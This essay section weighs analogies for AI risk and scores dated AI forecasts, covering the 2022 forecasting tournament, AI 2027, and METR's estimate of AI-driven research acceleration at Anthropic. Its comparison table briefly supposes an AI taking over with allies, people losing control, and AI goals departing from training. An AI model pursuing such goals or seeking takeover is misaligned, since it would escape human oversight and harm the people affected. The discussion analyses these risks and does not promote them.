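Nuclear inspections work mainly because every weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which an inspector can weigh. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. Only a few companies can make the best ones, and training a leading model takes many of them, housed in buildings that are hard to hide.

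After training, though, the model is a file. A thief can copy it without removing the original, which is impossible with plutonium. Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability. If that number fell to a third every year, a project that needs 90,000 chips now would need about 3,300 in three years, and inspectors would have to watch far more buildings. The comparison therefore supports limits on the largest training projects much better than limits on models that already exist.

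Maas notes that people who propose an international body for AI often bring in assumptions from the model they choose. Those who suggest a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency assume that AI is a dangerous material to guard, while those who suggest one like CERN, the European physics laboratory, assume that it is a science to share.

### How far each comparison goes

Several analogies usually support a conclusion better than one, provided they are independent. The analogies to evolution and to gorillas are not independent, because both rely on the rise of human beings, so a reader persuaded by both should count them as little more than one precedent.

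| Comparison | Feature said to carry over | Known difference | The most it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution: abilities | Abilities leapt ahead without specific selection for them | Culture ended a waste of learning that AI training doesn't share | Removing a bottleneck can speed up progress enormously |
| Human evolution: goals | People don't pursue what natural selection favoured | Natural selection shaped genes, while developers adjust the network itself | An AI's goals can depart from its training, with no estimate of how often |
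| People and gorillas | The more intelligent species decides what happens to the other | Gorillas did not design, train or test people | Losing control is worth taking seriously, and a great deal would depend on what the AI wanted |
| Conquistadors | A small force with a modest advantage won by gaining allies | AI runs on computers that people can switch off | A takeover might not require overwhelming strength at the start |
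| Nuclear weapons: danger | Rivals raced to build a dangerous technology | A bomb cannot act by itself | Fear of a rival can start a race and outlast the reason for it |
| Nuclear weapons: control | Few countries have the bomb, partly because inspectors can track its materials | Anyone with access can copy a model, and the chips needed may fall | Governments could limit the largest training projects while these need many scarce chips |

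## How forecasts of AI have fared

Unlike comparisons with gorillas or conquistadors, forecasts with dates can be scored. People have made many such forecasts about AI, and enough of the dates have now passed to show which mistakes are common.

### A tournament held just before ChatGPT

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually well. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

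Four of the answers concerned tests of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
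| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four questions aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models would probably get all four wrong. The superforecasters' probabilities therefore can't simply be multiplied together, which would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen. The table is better evidence of one large mistake than of four. The experts made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

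The participants were too optimistic about climate technology, however. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times as high, and the experts' was 60 times as high.

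These forecasters were not simply pessimistic about new technology. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they asked about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

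### Forecasts for a single year

Forecasters did better when they looked only a year ahead and had a recent trend to extend. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in the field, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
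| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
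| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Among the tests, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some forecasters had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because the scores would attract scrutiny.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the starting figure was out of date. But even with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. Even the participants, who probably expected faster AI progress than nearly anyone else, underestimated this growth. They also expected public concern to rise more than it did, when it hardly rose at all.

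OpenAI had rated as "medium" the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The forecasters also gave only a 30 percent chance that it would raise this rating to "high", which it did. A model could qualify as high-risk either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving a beginner meaningful help with making one. Many forecasters gave good reasons to doubt that a model would help experts in this way, but didn't expect one to help beginners.

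The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts repeatedly to track how their views change. This is the panel that split so widely over whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts, even the confident experts should be surprised by the date, because an 81 percent chance over 15 years, spread evenly, is about 10 percent a year. A 30 percent chance is little more than 2 percent a year. Scoring the forecasts only on whether a problem was solved by 2040 would not reflect this surprise, because a proof in 2026 and a proof in 2039 would count the same.

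### Marking AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* describes events month by month, so actual progress can be compared with the pace it predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress at roughly 65 percent of that pace.

SWE-bench Verified is an example of how such a figure arises. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. That is 2.5 points of progress instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The company's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

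The overall figure depends on how one combines these results. AI Futures Project averaged over categories, such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent, largely because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing at 66 percent of the pace shown on the group's published graph. But that graph contained an error, and the growth was 104 percent of the pace the group's model implied.

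A critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that the measure most central to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, had done much worse. AI Futures Project itself estimated that the speed-up was only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted, and explained that it had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. One of the scenario's authors replied to the critic that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

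A pace of 65 percent is not a bad result for this scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario at publication as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", so the AI 2027 team expected the world to move more slowly than their story. The result counts more against readers who took 2027 as the team's central forecast than against the team.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90 percent and used 75 percent in their calculations. Part of the rise may be because they dropped some old predictions about test scores and computing power. Their biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI, which participants in the 2025 survey had also misjudged.

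They also explained how they now forecast the "Automated Coder", an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Their simplest method starts with how much faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo thought it made them twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their speed without AI. He expected this gain to double every five months, and he expected the Automated Coder to arrive when programmers were 20 times as fast as without AI, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

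The forecast date depends heavily on how much AI speeds up work now, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff reported in April that AI made them four times as fast, and starting from that figure brings the date forward to September 2027. An experiment by METR had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 delays the date to spring 2030. Kokotajlo's overall median, after weighing several methods, was November 2027, and Eli Lifland's was January 2030.

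### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

Better evidence about the speed-up came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on access that outsiders rarely get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free use of its models.

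METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but this understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow before late 2025, which may make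 the later progress look more dramatic.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to models that reason before they answer. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if people do all the research.

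Outsiders can't check METR's judgment properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR's staff did not all agree on the conclusion, and they did not get to try the unreleased models themselves.

The investigation also showed how far public information can lag behind what a company knows. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Forecasters outside the company therefore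 had to guess partly at what AI could already do, a gap that is much easier to fix than uncertainty about the future.

### What the scenario's authors concluded

Five days after METR published its estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Attributing 80 percent of the extra 0.9 to AI gives roughly the same figure. They judged that this put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

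The scenario's arithmetic helps explain why. Better methods account for only half of its progress, so they must improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. In the scenario, they were improving only 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026.

Less than three months earlier, the team had published new forecasts from its model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and argued that the companies had been telling everybody about it for some time.

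When a result is very unlikely under a model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 4 percent chance that the true speed-up is at least 1.7. She also thinks an investigation like METR's would report such a speed-up 60 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. After reading such a report, she should raise her estimate to only 20 percent. Lifland and colleagues trusted METR much more than this forecaster does, and looked for faults in their own model. That seems reasonable, because METR had seen evidence that the model didn't include, but how surprising the result is depends on which of METR's figures one uses. If the true acceleration was 1.4 and AI caused 80 percent of it, AI's contribution was about 1.3, which is the top of Greenblatt's range.

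All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave such a system only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all office work will arrive before 2028.

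They reached these dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also took their existing model, kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and got a median of February 2027. This last figure deserves the least weight because it comes from the small share of runs that happened to match METR's estimate, in a model that they themselves believe went wrong somewhere. The agreement between the methods is also less impressive than it seems, because several start from the same evidence about Anthropic.

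Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew a similar conclusion from the public report. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation, and she had come third in the 2025 survey. She reasoned that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast, because they still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, discovering better methods three times as fast requires researchers to work nine times as fast. She thought the current speed-up might be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff had estimated twelvefold in informal polls where they voted with emoji, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

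Kokotajlo's median forecast has moved both later and earlier. It went from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing *AI 2027*, was 2029 for fully automated coding in early 2026, and returned to late 2027 by August. These dates are for slightly different milestones, and a forecaster should change his mind when the evidence changes. Still, the next forecast will probably differ from the November one by a year or more.

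### Wrong amounts, wrong order and things nobody listed

In most of these errors, forecasters asked about the right thing but got the amount wrong. They expected AI companies to earn about half of what they did, and carbon-capture machines to remove dozens of times more carbon dioxide than they did. A planner can prepare for such errors by using wide ranges and checking whether a policy still works if the true number is twice or half the expected one.

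Events can also happen in a different order than forecast. In *AI 2027*, China brings its AI projects together in mid-2026, before AI speeds up American research as much as METR now estimates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found no sign in August that China had done this, yet by November the research speed-up seemed to be ahead of schedule. The fictional OpenBrain can also protect itself from criminal gangs and disloyal employees by this point, but the update expressed doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI were that secure.

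A single figure for pace does not show errors like these. If events unfolded at 75 percent of the predicted pace, they would all come late but in the predicted order. If research speeds up before security improves, thieves could steal much more capable models. A government that planned to tighten security first could then find its plan useless, even if every event in the scenario eventually happened.

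Some forecasts left out relevant possibilities. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were, but in April 2025 the company removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the question had no answer. The *AI 2027* forecasters found a more important omission in their own model. Until recently, it did not account for the time it takes to train a new AI after researchers find a better method. Including that time made very fast progress less likely. The forecasters added that there might be "similar things" they hadn't thought of.

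Forecasting records probably contain too few errors of this kind, because somebody has to think of an outcome before asking about it. *AI 2027* tries to allow for them. When Lifland's original model gave December 2028 for an AI that outperforms the best programmers, he chose 2030 for his own forecast because of possible mistakes and unknown unknowns, and in August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. He and Brendan Halstead again made their forecasts later for this reason, but the next big surprise favoured earlier dates. A factor that forecasters have missed can speed things up as well as cause delays, though they often assume it will cause delays, as it usually does in building projects. Here they would have done better to widen the range in both directions than to move the median.

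### When AI makes the forecasts

AI systems now make forecasts too, and some may be as good as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some questions on ForecastBench, the institute's running test of forecasting accuracy, are about how a published data series, such as a share price, will change. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

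The top system, from Cassi AI, broke each question into smaller ones, searched for recent information and combined the answers of several models. The institute's test gave a p-value of 0.41. This means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this favourable to one side about 41 percent of the time. So there is no good evidence that either is better, but this does not show that they are equal.

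Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises several objections. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but most of its points are fair:

- The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and estimates how they would do on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.
- The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally work in teams, which are more accurate than individuals.
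- Many questions are about matters such as sports results and temperatures, for which plenty of data exists. Governments and companies more often ask about new situations with little data.
- AI systems may be copying. An older model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

The last objection matters most for superhuman AI. A system that copies a good market scores well, but it can't help when there is no market, or when the people trading know as little as everyone else. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on American interest rates, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

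Some more recent evidence comes from contests where people and AI systems answer the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup in spring 2026 and an AI came third. The contest had only about 50 questions, so luck played a large part. The post concludes that the best people and the best systems are too close to rank, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

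Comparing AI systems with the best human teams is an unusually clear test of Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. They would expect a tie. If AI systems keep improving and become much more accurate than the best human teams, a central part of their argument will have failed. According to Astral Codex Ten, the answer should be clear within two years.

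Systems that forecast ordinary questions well may not do as well on extraordinary events. Scott Alexander asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres, and they gave it chances of 1 percent and 2.2 percent. Alexander, whose allies are putting much money and effort into such a treaty, rejected the forecasts because he thought the question was too unlike those the systems are known to be good at. He admitted that it looked bad to do this the first time they challenged his views. He may still be right, since superforecasters with excellent records on elections and wars did worse than AI experts on the AI questions of 2022.

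### Whether good forecasters should be trusted about the distant future

The organisers of the 2022 tournament had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust. But forecasters' accuracy over the next three years had close to zero correlation with any of their beliefs about long-term risks, including human extinction by 2100. In the 2025 survey too, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

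These results show no pattern, so a person's score so far is no reason to prefer their view of the risk. Some people's long-term forecasts may still be better than others', since most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and may have required different skills.

All the forecasts that have resolved so far were about AI without general superhuman ability. They covered test scores, revenue and the speed of research that people still direct. Bot Mutiny notes that METR did not find AI able to make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Extending trends has worked well partly because the same kind of people kept doing the same kind of work, and that might stop being true just when AI starts to outperform them.

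The tournament's next answers are due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts a 9 percent chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, both groups will have greatly underestimated AI progress again. His answer would not settle what such a system would do. A forecast of human extinction is even harder to score, because nobody would be left to record that it came true.
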